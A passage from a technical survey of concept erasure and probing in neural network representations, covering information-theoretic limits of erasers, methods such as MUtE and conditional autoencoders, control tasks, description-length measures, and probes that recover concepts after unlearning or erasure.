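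They also consider erasers that leak some information. If an eraser must keep at least u bits about X, the smallest possible leakage lies between

max(0, u − H(X | Z)) and u · I(X; Z)/H(X).

A crude eraser achieves the upper value: it passes the vector on unchanged with probability u/H(X) and otherwise outputs a blank.

Whether an eraser can reach the limit of H(X | Z) depends on how the vectors are distributed within each class. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that X determines Z. Under that assumption, an eraser can reach the limit if the vectors of each class can be matched one-to-one with those of every other class, so that matched vectors are equally common within their classes. The eraser then maps matched vectors to the same output. For parity, it can do this by deleting one of the k signs, which leaves k − 1 bits, all independent of Z. The limit is also k − 1 bits.

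They state that the limit cannot be reached when no such pairing exists, and for unequal classes they look for a randomised eraser that comes close. This requires finding a joint distribution with the lowest possible entropy, an NP-hard problem that they solve approximately with a greedy algorithm. Their claim is correct for deterministic erasers, but a randomised eraser can always reach the limit. One such eraser has an output with one slot per class. It puts the real vector in its own class's slot and fills each other slot with a fresh random draw from that slot's class. The slots then have the same joint distribution whatever Z is, so the output is independent of Z. Anyone who later learns Z can pick out the real vector, so the output keeps all H(X | Z) bits.

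Such an eraser would be a poor choice for most purposes, which shows that counting bits about X is a weak measure of damage. Suppose each vector records only a person's gender and whether they are a surgeon or a nurse, with all four combinations equally common. The limit is 1 bit, and three very different erasers reach it:

| What the eraser outputs | Bits about X | Bits about gender | Bits about profession |
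|---|---|---|---|
| The profession | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Whether the person is a female surgeon or male nurse, or one of the other two | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A woman's profession and a man's, one real and one random | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The second eraser removes everything about profession that a decoder could use without being given the person's gender. The problem is that mutual information includes bits whether or not anyone can use them, which is also the problem that led to V-information.

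If a task depends on the concept, even the best eraser has to remove some information about the task. By the argument above, an output independent of the concept Z can carry at most H(Y | Z) bits about a task label Y. Akbari and colleagues varied how strongly sentiment depended on dialect by resampling tweets. When happy and sad tweets had the same mix of dialects, reducing dialect accuracy to 55 per cent lowered sentiment accuracy only from 75.4 to 74.5 per cent. When 80 per cent of happy tweets were in African-American English and 80 per cent of sad tweets were in Standard American English, sentiment accuracy fell from 72.4 to 57.8 per cent.

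Some of that loss was unavoidable. After perfect erasure, a classifier must predict "happy" equally often for both dialects. But in data with this skew, if happy and sad tweets are equally common, 80 per cent of tweets in one dialect are happy and only 20 per cent in the other. No such classifier can then be more than 70 per cent accurate, even if the original vectors determined the sentiment completely.

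### MUtE: a separate map for each class

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) extends the pairing idea to continuous vectors. An ideal MUtE eraser identifies a vector's class, then applies an invertible map chosen for that class. The maps send every class to the same distribution, so the output is independent of Z. Because each map is invertible, the original vector can be recovered from the output if Z is known.

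Infinitely many sets of maps do this, including ones that pair vectors as badly as the second eraser in the table. MUtE favours maps that pair each vector with one shifted by roughly the difference between the class centres, in line with the common finding that language models represent many concepts as directions. The algorithm alternates between rotating all the vectors together and transforming each coordinate, separately for each class, so that it follows a standard normal distribution. With enough suitable rotations, every class approaches the same multivariate normal distribution.

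The guarantee assumes that every class has positive density everywhere and that a predictor always identifies the class correctly. These assumptions can't both hold, because no predictor can always be right when any vector could have come from any class. Saillenfest acknowledges that overlap makes some errors unavoidable and treats the perfect predictor as an idealisation. He shows that misclassified vectors reduce the progress made at each step, which prevents exact convergence.

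Suppose two equally common classes of numbers are normally distributed with variance 1 and means −1 and 1. The best decoder is 84 per cent accurate before erasure. If the eraser is given the true class, it can make the two distributions identical by shifting each to mean 0. If it instead infers the class from the sign of the number, the best decoder is still 64 per cent accurate after one pass. Only experiments can therefore show how much protection, if any, MUtE provides on real vectors.

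### Erasure with a conditional autoencoder

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, avoid having to identify the class during erasure. They train an encoder, which sees only X, together with a decoder network that tries to reconstruct X from the encoder's output and the true value of Z. The training objective is

average squared reconstruction error + λ · HSIC(h(X), Z),

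where h(X) is the encoder's output and λ sets the weight on erasure. The reconstruction term rewards the encoder for keeping whatever Z does not already supply.

They call an erased representation *perfectly nonlinearly guarded* if it meets two conditions:

- h(X) is independent of Z.
- No other deterministic function of X that is independent of Z carries more information about X.

Guardedness in the rest of the literature requires only the first condition. The second is about preservation, and a constant vector would fail it.

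The theorem assumes that X is discrete and is an injective function of Z and a variable U, which is independent of Z and contains everything else. If the reconstruction is perfect and h(X) is independent of Z, then I(h(X); X) = H(X | Z) = H(U), and both conditions hold. This follows from the bound above, because h(X) and Z together determine X when the reconstruction is perfect.

The table showed a weakness in this definition. Let U be the profession in that example. The second eraser's output is independent of gender and allows perfect reconstruction when combined with gender, so it counts as perfectly nonlinearly guarded even though it reveals nothing about profession by itself. For a separate result about changing a concept's value, Simai and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no rearrangement of U's values preserves their probabilities. This assumption is reasonable for a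 discrete variable with unequal probabilities, but continuous variables always allow such rearrangements. In practice, smooth networks may tend to produce sensible pairings, and the tests on profession give some evidence of this.

Training isn't guaranteed to reach the theorem's ideal conditions. U and Z may also be dependent, as profession and gender are in real biographies. The paper explores this dependence with synthetic data in which one of three coordinates of U increasingly determines Z. A neural probe for Z stayed near chance throughout, while the encoder gradually lost the coordinate tied to Z and kept the other two.

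The table below lists results on Bias in Bios with BERT vectors. FaRM and KRaM are earlier methods that train neural networks with objectives from rate–distortion theory. The rows down to LEOPARD come from Saillenfest and Lemberger, and the last three are approximate figures from Simai and colleagues. Small differences between these two groups of rows mean little because the teams used different test procedures.

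| Method | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| Guess the most common value | 53.5 | 33.5 |
| FaRM | 58.8 | 55.6 |
| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | 56 | 56 |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | 56 | 61 |
| Conditional autoencoder | 56 | 74 |

The autoencoder kept much more information about profession than the other methods at a similar level of gender accuracy, without using profession labels. It also beat Obliviator on vectors from three other language models, although the comparison on LLaMA was at a gender accuracy of 63 per cent, well above chance.

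### Is nonlinear erasure intractable?

Belrose and colleagues conjectured in the 2023 LEACE paper that erasing a concept against general nonlinear decoders is intractable without damaging the rest of the representation. Whether later work contradicts this conjecture depends on what counts as damage.

If damage is measured in bits lost about X, the conjecture seems to overstate it. The eraser with one slot per class loses only I(X; Z) bits, the smallest possible amount, and requires only the value of Z and the ability to draw new vectors from each class. But most people who erase a concept want a later classifier to be able to use what remains, and this eraser makes that harder by mixing the real vector with the newly drawn ones.

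If damage means a loss of usable information, the experiments are encouraging but don't refute the conjecture. The autoencoder reduced profession accuracy by only about 6 points, much less than earlier methods. But gender could still be predicted from its output with accuracy 2 or 3 points above the base rate, and the proof of independence doesn't apply to the encoder that training produced. The guarantees for LEOPARD, Obliviator and MUtE also apply to ideal erasers rather than the trained ones. Some damage is unavoidable when the task depends on the concept, however much computation is available. A counterexample would have to be an efficient eraser that provably makes real network vectors independent of the concept and does little damage beyond that unavoidable amount, and none of these methods provides one.

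## How the choice of decoder class changes the verdict

The weight a probing result deserves depends on which decoders succeeded and which failed. For example, Akbari and colleagues' neural attackers could not decode a concept that a support vector machine could.

### Success and failure as evidence

Among decoder classes that contain the constant decoders, a concept that is absent relative to one class is also absent relative to its subclasses, so presence carries over to larger classes. If a linear decoder succeeds, the concept is also present relative to neural networks, but if every linear decoder fails, a neural network might still succeed. A result is therefore most informative when it shows presence relative to a small class or absence relative to a large one.

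In 2025, Merullo and colleagues studied how two language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, represent relations between words. They found linear representations for relations whose words often occur together, such as country and capital, but not for rarer pairings such as company and CEO. The first kind of relation also counts as present for any richer class of decoders that includes the linear ones. The models may still store the rarer ones in some nonlinear form.

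*Beyond Decodability* points out that a probe for grammatical category may succeed by identifying the word, since many words almost always belong to one category. The category is still present in the sense used here, because a decoder can predict it from the vector. But the probe's success doesn't show that the network represents grammatical category separately from the words.

### The case for the strongest decoder

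Pimentel and colleagues recommend the strongest decoder available, because it gives the tightest bound on the mutual information. For each estimate, they trained 50 networks with randomly chosen settings and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. They also reject the worry that a strong probe might "learn the task" instead of reading the vector. If a function of the vector predicts the concept on new inputs, the vector carries the information, however hard that function was to find.

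Strong decoders suit claims of absence, since their failure rules out more ways the concept could be encoded. But the vectors of a left-to-right language model almost certainly determine the prompt, so if a strong probe misses a concept that is plain from the prompt, its training probably just failed to find a way to decode it.

### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) examined how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own ability to memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, drawn with the frequencies of the real tags, and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this *control task* only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. The *selectivity* of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

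They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network gained 0.1 points on the real tags and more than 20 on the random ones, so Hewitt and Liang suggest that its small advantage over the linear probe may come from extra capacity alone. Selectivity can also prevent a false claim of absence. With a one-hidden-layer probe, ELMo's second layer had a selectivity of 8.8 on part of speech, against 1.6 for a network with untrained layers on top of the same word vectors. Words were harder to identify from the second layer, so the probe must have relied on something other than word identity. Judged by accuracy alone, the second layer would seem to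 have learned nothing about part of speech, since it scored 97.0 per cent and the untrained network scored 97.1.

Pimentel and colleagues object that the best possible "probe" for a control task is a lookup table, so a researcher who maximises selectivity is choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, because knowing a language involves a good deal of it. They propose using a *control function*, which removes part of the vector's information, such as everything about context, and measuring how much better a probe does on the full vector. Using word-level fastText vectors as the control, they found that BERT's vectors gave between 0.05 and 0.55 bits more information about grammatical dependencies in all eleven languages. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction between a rich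 representation and a probe that has learned the task. They also find that control tasks and control functions have the same error, apart from irrelevant terms, and that in practice the two criteria largely identify the same probes as good.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a different objection, based on a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although it ranked as the most selective in the paper's other tests. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a representation can't encode random tags.

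The objection is sound because a random tag is a function of the word, so any vector that identifies the word also carries the tag. A linear probe got 71.2 per cent of the random tags right, so under the predictive definition of absence they are present even relative to linear decoders. If we divide a vocabulary into random groups, the groups' mean vectors will almost never be exactly equal, so a concept is unlikely to be exactly absent relative to linear decoders unless someone has erased it.

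Low selectivity isn't evidence of absence either. One of Hewitt and Liang's probes predicted which word each word in a sentence depends on with 92.3 per cent accuracy, yet its selectivity was −0.7. A control task can still help support a claim of absence by testing the probe itself. If the probe learns random tags for the same words but can't predict the concept, its failure is less likely to be due to a general lack of capacity or data. This check is incomplete because a concept that depends on context may be harder to compute than a lookup from words to tags.

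Later work adapts the controls to the shortcuts a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early positions, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, leaving position as the only useful information. All 50 probes for the main results beat this control, by a mean of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

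### Matching the decoder to the reader

The decoder class can also be chosen to match whatever will read the representation. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the idea to Saphra and Lopez, who argued in 2019 that simple probes can reveal whether the information in a vector would be easy to use later. If a bank feeds vectors only to a logistic regression, it only needs to know what log-linear decoders can extract from them, which can be tested.

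It's often hard to say who or what will read a representation. Inside a network the next layer is usually nonlinear, and outside it other people may obtain the vectors. In vertical federated learning, for example, several organisations hold different features of the same records and send vectors to a partner that holds the labels. The partner can train any decoder it likes. A claim of absence should at least cover the decoders its intended reader could use, and testing a larger class that contains them leaves a margin in case the reader changes.

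### Measuring the cost of decoding

Another approach gives up the yes-or-no question and asks how much effort it takes to predict the concept. Let L(i) be the expected log loss of a probe trained on i labelled vectors. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, write several measures in terms of this curve:

description length of n labels = L(1) + L(2) + … + L(n)

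surplus description length = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), summed over all i

sample complexity = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε

Here ε is a loss that the researcher considers good enough.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, explain description length as a communication problem. Two people have the vectors, but only one has the labels, which she must send to the other in as few bits as possible. She sends the first block of labels without using the vectors. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its probabilities to encode the next block. The number of bits this takes equals the probe's log loss on the new block. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process until none remain. The message is short if the probe becomes accurate after few examples. Voita and Titov also tried a code that counts the bits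 needed to send the probe's weights, and it gave similar results.

They applied this to Hewitt and Liang's control task. On ELMo's lowest layer, which ignores context, a probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 per cent) than on the real ones (93.7 per cent), but the description length was much greater for the random tags (302 kilobits compared with 173). Across ten probe settings, the random tags had higher accuracy in eight and a greater description length in all ten.

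Under a description-length definition, a concept would count as absent if using the vectors didn't shorten the message needed to send its labels. The verdict depends on the number of labels. Suppose the vectors save 0.1 bits per label, but learning the probe adds 2,000 bits to the message. The savings exceed 2,000 bits only with more than 20,000 labels, so the concept looks absent in a smaller dataset and present in a larger one.

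Whitney and colleagues criticise description length for depending on the sample size. When they compared ELMo's layers on part of speech, the lowest layer had the shortest code with 461 labelled examples, but the first contextual layer had the shortest with 474,838. Their own measures fix the target loss instead of the sample size. To reach a loss of 0.1, the first contextual layer needed 237,967 examples. Even 474,838 weren't enough for the lowest layer, so the method gives a lower bound on the number needed. This doesn't show that part of speech is absent from the lowest layer, because the loss there was already down to 0.17 and a probe could predict most tags.

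They also describe a case in which a few more training examples make a nearly unreadable concept perfectly readable. Let X be a string of d random bits and let Z be the parity of a fixed but unknown subset of them. Gaussian elimination, the usual method for solving linear equations, identifies the subset once the training set contains d linearly independent strings. If d is 100 and the learner has only 90 such strings, it can work out the label of one new string in 1,024 and must guess the rest. With ten more linearly independent strings, it makes no errors. The V-information for parity decoders is 1 bit throughout, because it doesn't account for how many examples are needed to find the best decoder. A logistic regression would never succeed if the subset had two or more bits.

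One can also plot the lowest achievable loss against the complexity of the decoder. For the parity of k signs and polynomial decoders, this curve is flat at 1 bit up to degree k − 1 and drops to zero at degree k. Each measure gives a different meaning to "absent":

| Measure | The concept is absent if |
|---|---|
| V-information | it is zero |
| Description length of n labels | the code with the vectors is no shorter than the best code without them |
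| Surplus description length | it is infinite for every ε below the trivial loss |
| Sample complexity | no number of examples reaches any ε below the trivial loss |
| Loss against complexity | the loss stays at the trivial level up to a stated complexity |

These measures show how hard a concept is to read, but Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that each one depends on the choice of learning algorithm, including the probe's architecture. Anyone who claims that a concept is hard to read therefore has to specify the algorithm, just as anyone who claims that it is absent has to specify the decoder class.

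### Encryption and limits on computation

Sometimes decoding would take more computation than anyone could perform, as when someone intercepts an encrypted message without the key. Cryptographers have an exact definition for this situation.

Let Z be a fair bit, encrypted with a public-key cipher, in which anyone can encrypt with the public key but decryption requires a private key. Let X consist of the public key and the encrypted bit. Only one value of Z could have produced this pair, so X determines Z, and the mutual information between them is 1 bit. The encryption has to include fresh randomness, or a decoder could find Z by encrypting both 0 and 1 and seeing which result matches.

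Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced such ciphers in the 1980s, along with a standard for judging them called *semantic security*. It requires that whatever an efficient algorithm can work out about a message from its encryption, an efficient algorithm can work out almost as well without it. For a fair bit and a key of length k, this means that every decoder D that runs in polynomial time satisfies

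P(D(X) = Z) ≤ ½ + ν(k),

where ν(k) eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and every other inverse power of k. This closely resembles guardedness in terms of accuracy. The decoders are those that run in polynomial time, and the tolerance shrinks as the key grows.

The guarantee is conditional, since nobody has proved that any public-key cipher is secure. It also describes what happens as keys grow, whereas a particular network has vectors of a fixed size. To claim computational absence for one network, one would have to specify a limit on computation, such as a number of operations, and the largest advantage a decoder could gain within that limit.

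If the same key pair is used for every input, a small, fast decoder with the private key written into it can read every bit. The concept is therefore present relative to the class of all small decoders, with the full 1 bit of V-information. But without the key, no efficient search of that class can find a decoder that reads it. Training on labelled examples doesn't help, because anyone with the public key can produce as many as they like, so if training worked, it would break the cipher. If each input has its own key pair, no small decoder can contain all the private keys, and the concept is absent relative to the class.

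We have little reason to expect ordinary training to produce encrypted vectors. If a network's later layers use the concept, they must be able to decrypt it, so the concept would be hidden only from people who lack the weights. Still, the mutual information could be high even if every practical decoder fails.

### Othello and the definition of the concept

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues probed Othello-GPT, a model trained on Othello games, and read the state of the board accurately from its vectors with nonlinear probes but not with linear ones. Linear probes succeeded when Nanda and colleagues later replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours". According to Lee and colleagues, the poor linear results for black and white could have been mistaken for evidence of a nonlinear representation.

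The four points in the plane help explain the difference. Let M be +1 if a stone belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 otherwise, and let T be +1 if it is Black's turn and −1 otherwise. A stone is black exactly when M × T = 1. Suppose the vector stores M and T along separate directions and all four combinations are equally common. Because colour depends on the product of M and T, the V-information about colour is zero for log-linear decoders, but the same decoders can read M perfectly. Real vectors may not fit this picture exactly, but it shows how a linear probe can fail on one label and succeed on an equivalent one.

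Nanda's team relabelled the stones from black and white to the current player's and the opponent's, so the probe no longer had to multiply ownership by whose turn it was to recover colour. Linear decoders did read colour poorly, but it would have been a mistake to infer from this that the model didn't keep track of the board.

### Probes after unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Researchers often check the result by looking at the model's output, but that output comes from a single decoder. The decoder's failure is therefore weak evidence that the model's vectors have lost anything. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that four unlearning methods tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, reduced output accuracy on a forgotten class to between 0 and 0.02 per cent. Linear probes newly trained on the same models' vectors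 recovered the class with 70 to 83 per cent accuracy.

Some of a probe's accuracy on a forgotten class would be there even if the network had never seen the class. In *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared unlearned networks with networks retrained from scratch without the class. On six datasets, linear probes could tell the forgotten class from the others with 54 to 83 per cent accuracy even in the retrained networks, because images of an unfamiliar kind still look different from the rest and the vectors reflect this. Yu and colleagues therefore look at how much more accurate the probe is on the unlearned network than on the retrained one. For chest X-rays, the boundary unlearning method brought output accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, but the probe reached 94.7 per cent, about 15 points above the retrained baseline.

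They also tried a stronger class of decoders on CIFAR-10, replacing the linear probes with multilayer perceptrons. This raised accuracy from 90.2 to 93.5 per cent on models unlearned by fine-tuning, but lowered it from 88.1 to 87.1 per cent on those unlearned by boundary unlearning. The verdict didn't change, because the linear probes had already detected the unlearned class. A large enough perceptron can reproduce any linear decoder, so the small fall must come from training or chance rather than the class of decoders. Researchers can test only the decoders that training finds, not every decoder in the class.

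When the task was to forget individual images instead of a whole class, the linear probes scored about 50 per cent for every method. These methods included fine-tuning, which had hardly changed the vectors in the class experiments, so the score isn't evidence that the information was absent. Yu and colleagues conclude that linear probes can't verify this kind of forgetting.

With language models, changing the decoder can reverse the verdict. Earlier work had checked for leftover knowledge with linear probes and multiple-choice questions. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) instead trained a small decoder on each layer's hidden states to write out answers to questions about the forgotten material, then tested it on held-out questions. A model could fail every multiple-choice question while the decoder still recovered the answers. As with images, the relevant baseline is a model that never saw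 the material, because a decoder trained on some of the answers may be able to guess others.

### What unrestricted maps can find

Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. A researcher chooses a map from hidden states to the algorithm's variables, edits a hidden state in the way that corresponds to changing one variable, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Most studies use linear maps, although the definition doesn't require them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allow arbitrarily powerful maps and prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, some map passes this test for any neural network and any algorithm, including algorithms the network never learned.

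A test that every network passes can't show that an algorithm is missing. Networks can fail if the test restricts which maps it allows, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade off the maps' complexity against their accuracy. Decoders raise the same problem, since a linear probe may miss a concept that the network stores nonlinearly and uses.

Even a modest decoder can often recover a concept from layers that have learned nothing. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random matrices. A probe with two hidden layers still identified parts of speech with 95.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 97.8 per cent for the trained model's first contextual layer. Description length separated the two more clearly, at 294 kilobits for the random layers and 192 for the trained one. The random layers had mixed the word vectors, but this class of probe could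 still decode the tags. If the same probes, trained in the same way, had failed on a trained layer, that failure would have been informative, because random mixing alone had not made them fail.

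## What later layers and classifiers can recover

A claim of absence describes the vector X at one point in a computation. X usually goes on to a later step t, such as another layer or a classifier, and a decoder can also read the output t(X). If Z is absent from X relative to V, it may or may not be absent from t(X).

### The composition rule

A restricted class keeps the protection of the data processing inequality if it contains every decoder of the form "apply t, then f". To allow for steps that change the size of the vector, let U be the class that reads t(X) and V the class that reads X, with the same constant decoders in both. If "apply t, then f" is in V for every f in U, then for any loss L,

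inf over f in U of E[L(f(t(X)), Z)] ≥ inf over g in V of E[L(g(X), Z)].

The trivial loss is the same for X and t(X), so decoders in the class can't reduce it more with t(X) than with X. If X is guarded to within ε, so is t(X), and the same holds after any number of steps that each meet the condition.

For linear decoders, every linear step meets this condition, including an average of several token vectors with fixed weights. Most of the steps that make a network deep don't meet it, because activation functions are nonlinear, attention computes its weights from the input, and normalisation divides a vector by its own size. Normalisation alone can undo a guarantee that a concept is absent. In the earlier one-dimensional example, with one class at −1 or +9 and the other at +1 or −9, the log-linear V-information is zero. Dividing each number by its size leaves only its sign, which agrees with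 the class 90 per cent of the time, and the V-information rises to 0.53 bits.

### Classifiers with two answers

Suppose someone erases gender from a set of vectors and then trains a yes-or-no classifier on them. Ravfogel and colleagues asked whether a decoder could still recover gender from the classifier's answers. The answer for an edited vector x is Ŷ, which equals 1 when θᵀx + φ > 0 and 0 otherwise. For decoders that round their output to δ or 1 − δ, they proved that if the edited vectors have less than ε bits of V-information about a two-valued concept Z, then Ŷ also has less than ε bits.

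The proof is an application of the composition rule. A rounded decoder that reads Ŷ either gives the same output for both answers, which makes it a constant, or gives δ for one and 1 − δ for the other. In the second case its output switches where θᵀx + φ crosses zero, so it is also a rounded log-linear decoder of the vector. (The proof assumes that no vector lies exactly on the boundary.)

Ordinary log-linear decoders don't have this property. In the four-point example, where Z is the sign of x₁x₂, their V-information is zero. Let Ŷ be 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 1, which happens only at (1, 1), and 0 otherwise. When Ŷ is 1, Z is always +. When Ŷ is 0, which happens three times in four, Z is + with probability 1/3. The remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.69 bits, so Ŷ gives a log-linear decoder 0.31 bits about Z, although no such decoder can get any from X. To get those bits from X directly, a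 decoder's probability for + would have to jump from 1/3 to 1 at the boundary. A logistic curve with large weights can approximate a jump from 0 to 1, but not one that starts at 1/3.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the four points are not guarded against rounded decoders. With δ above ½, such a decoder pays −log₂ δ when its answer is right and −log₂(1 − δ) when it is wrong, so its loss depends only on its accuracy:

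V-information for rounded decoders = gain in accuracy × log₂(δ/(1 − δ)).

A linear threshold gains 25 percentage points on the four points. At δ = 0.9, that gives 0.79 bits both before and after the classifier. The theorem is therefore about accuracy, and equal class means don't guarantee its premise. A threshold can separate two classes with 99 per cent accuracy even when their means are equal, and a yes-or-no answer can then leak 0.92 of a possible 1 bit.

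Ravfogel and colleagues also proved a bound directly in terms of accuracy. Their independence gap is the sum, over the classifier's possible answers, of the difference in how often the two groups receive each answer. If the groups are equally common and no linear decoder gains ε or more in accuracy, the gap is at most 4ε.

To see where the 4 comes from, let d be the difference between the groups' rates of "yes". The rates of "no" differ by the same amount, so the gap is 2|d|. Guessing the group from the classifier's answer, or from the opposite answer if that is more accurate, is right with probability ½ + |d|/2. Guardedness keeps |d|/2 below ε, so the gap stays below 4ε. The four points reach this limit because the classifier labels half of one group "yes" and none of the other, which gives a gap of 1 and an accuracy gain of 0.25. To keep the rates of "yes" within 5 percentage points of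 each other, we would need ε = 0.025, so no linear threshold could identify the group more than 52.5 per cent of the time.

The bound holds however unevenly the groups are spread over the task's labels, but only if the groups are equally common overall. In the earlier example, one input in ten has the property, with a probability of 15 per cent when X is +1 and 5 per cent when X is −1. Knowing X doesn't improve accuracy in predicting the property, so the premise holds for every positive ε. Yet a classifier that outputs yes when X is +1 does so for 75 per cent of inputs with the property and 47 per cent of those without it.

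### Classifiers with more answers

Earlier work on erasure assumed that a later layer couldn't recover an erased concept if the layer was linear, like the one that scores possible next words in a language model. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that this assumption is flawed because of what happens after scoring. The scores are linear functions of the vector, so they stay guarded, but a classifier then picks the highest score or passes them all through a softmax, and both steps are nonlinear.

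In the four-point example, a classifier with four classes can recover the full bit. If the class scores are x₁ + x₂, −x₁ + x₂, −x₁ − x₂ and x₁ − x₂, the highest score identifies the quadrant, which determines Z. A log-linear decoder that receives the predicted class as four indicator variables can then approach a loss of zero.

Their theorem generalises this. Suppose that several hyperplanes cut the space into regions and that all the vectors in a region share one value of Z. Each region has its own class, and a vector's score for that class is the sum of its signed distances from the hyperplanes, each counted as positive on the region's side. For the class of the region containing the vector, every term is positive. Any other class has the same terms with at least one sign flipped, so it scores lower. For a balanced concept with two values, log-linear decoders can then recover as close to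 1 bit as we like from the predicted class, even if the original vectors were log-linearly guarded.

Far fewer classes are often enough. The four points need only three, with scores x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0 and −x₁ − x₂ − 1. The second score is the highest exactly when the signs differ. A classifier can recover the parity of ten signs in the same way with 11 classes, one for each possible sum, although the signs have 1,024 combinations.

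| What a decoder receives | Log-linear V-information about Z (bits) |
|---|---|
| The four points, or any linear function of them | 0 |
| The answer to "is x₁ + x₂ above 1?" | 0.31 |
| The highest of three suitable scores | 1 |

Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT's vectors for short biographies. They used RLACE to guard the vectors against gender, after which log-linear models predicted gender at most 2 per cent above the majority rate. When they trained ordinary classifiers to tell two professions apart, for 15 pairs of professions, the predictions leaked little about gender. A binary classifier trained specifically to reveal gender leaked more, though less than the unedited vectors did. They attribute this leak to RLACE's imperfect generalisation to new data.

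The protection failed when there were more labels. With 4 to 8 labels, a softmax classifier trained together with a second classifier, which guessed gender from the first one's predicted label, recovered almost all the information about gender.

The labels in that experiment were chosen during training to reveal gender, not to stand for professions, and the two classifiers together amount to a neural network with 4 to 8 hidden units. The experiment shows that a very small nonlinear decoder could read gender from the guarded vectors and that a set of labels could in principle carry it, but not that a classifier trained to predict professions would leak nearly as much.

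### Recovery within a deep network

Any hidden layer of a deep network can recover an erased concept, as the multiclass classifier did. On the four points, two rectified linear units, max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, −x₁ − x₂), are enough. Their sum is 2 when Z is + and 0 when Z is −, so the next linear decoder can predict Z perfectly. Ordinary training might not produce such units, so whether a network recovers an erased concept has to be tested experimentally.

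Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, tested this in AION-1, a model trained on astronomical surveys. They used it to predict a galaxy's redshift from brightness measurements and an image. Redshift is the stretching of a galaxy's light, which astronomers use to infer its distance. One property they studied was the galaxy's spatial extent, measured by how much of its light falls outside a small aperture.

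One study fitted a LEACE eraser to the token-averaged output of the first of a model's twelve blocks, then applied it to every token. On 13,551 galaxies held out from fitting, the R² of a newly trained linear probe for spatial extent fell there from 0.903 to about 0. After the attention sub-layer of the second block, the R² was 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the unedited model, and at the end of the encoder it was 0.913, compared with 0.936.

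The erased averages have zero covariance with spatial extent, and the second block adds its attention output to them. Any covariance in the sum must therefore have come through the attention sub-layer, which could have computed spatial extent from nonlinear traces. A simpler route is also possible because the guarantee covered only the average over tokens. Individual tokens can still covary with spatial extent if those covariances cancel in the average, and they may no longer cancel when attention weights the tokens unequally. Zhang and colleagues point out that their measurements don't establish whether the encoder recomputed the old representation or formed a different one.

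The spatial extent that reappeared was almost as easy to read as before, but it didn't fully replace what the eraser had removed. With the eraser in place, the R² of a linear probe for redshift at the end of the encoder fell by 0.054, compared with 0.011 for a control eraser fitted to shuffled labels.

### Silent outputs

A concept can also vanish at a later point in a network while remaining readable earlier. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied this in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, using networks small enough to trace by hand. Each network compresses 16 numbers, most of them zero, into a vector of four numbers and then reconstructs the original 16. In the main experiment, two of the inputs, A and B, push that vector in opposite directions. They kept the encoder fixed and trained the rest of the network to stop outputting B.

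Afterwards, B's output was almost always zero, and its AUROC for detecting whether B was present was 0.505, close to chance. The score before thresholding still rose with B, but training had lowered a bias until the score rarely exceeded the threshold of zero. When Samanta and colleagues restored only that bias to its earlier value, the AUROC rose to 0.815 on average over 100 networks. At a false-positive rate of about 1 per cent, the restored output detected 36 per cent of the inputs that contained B.

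A larger output isn't enough to count as recovery. Replacing the threshold with an absolute value raised B's output, but the AUROC fell to 0.159 because inputs with only A now produced larger values than inputs with only B. A test limited to inputs that contain B would have missed this.

When the encoder could also train, restoring the bias no longer helped, and the AUROC of a linear probe on the four-number vector dropped from 0.867 to 0.511. B was now nearly absent relative to linear decoders. A gradient-boosted tree model, which is more flexible, still reached 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression. Adding noise equal to a tenth of the vector's original typical size reduced the tree model's AUROC to 0.502, so the remaining signal was faint.

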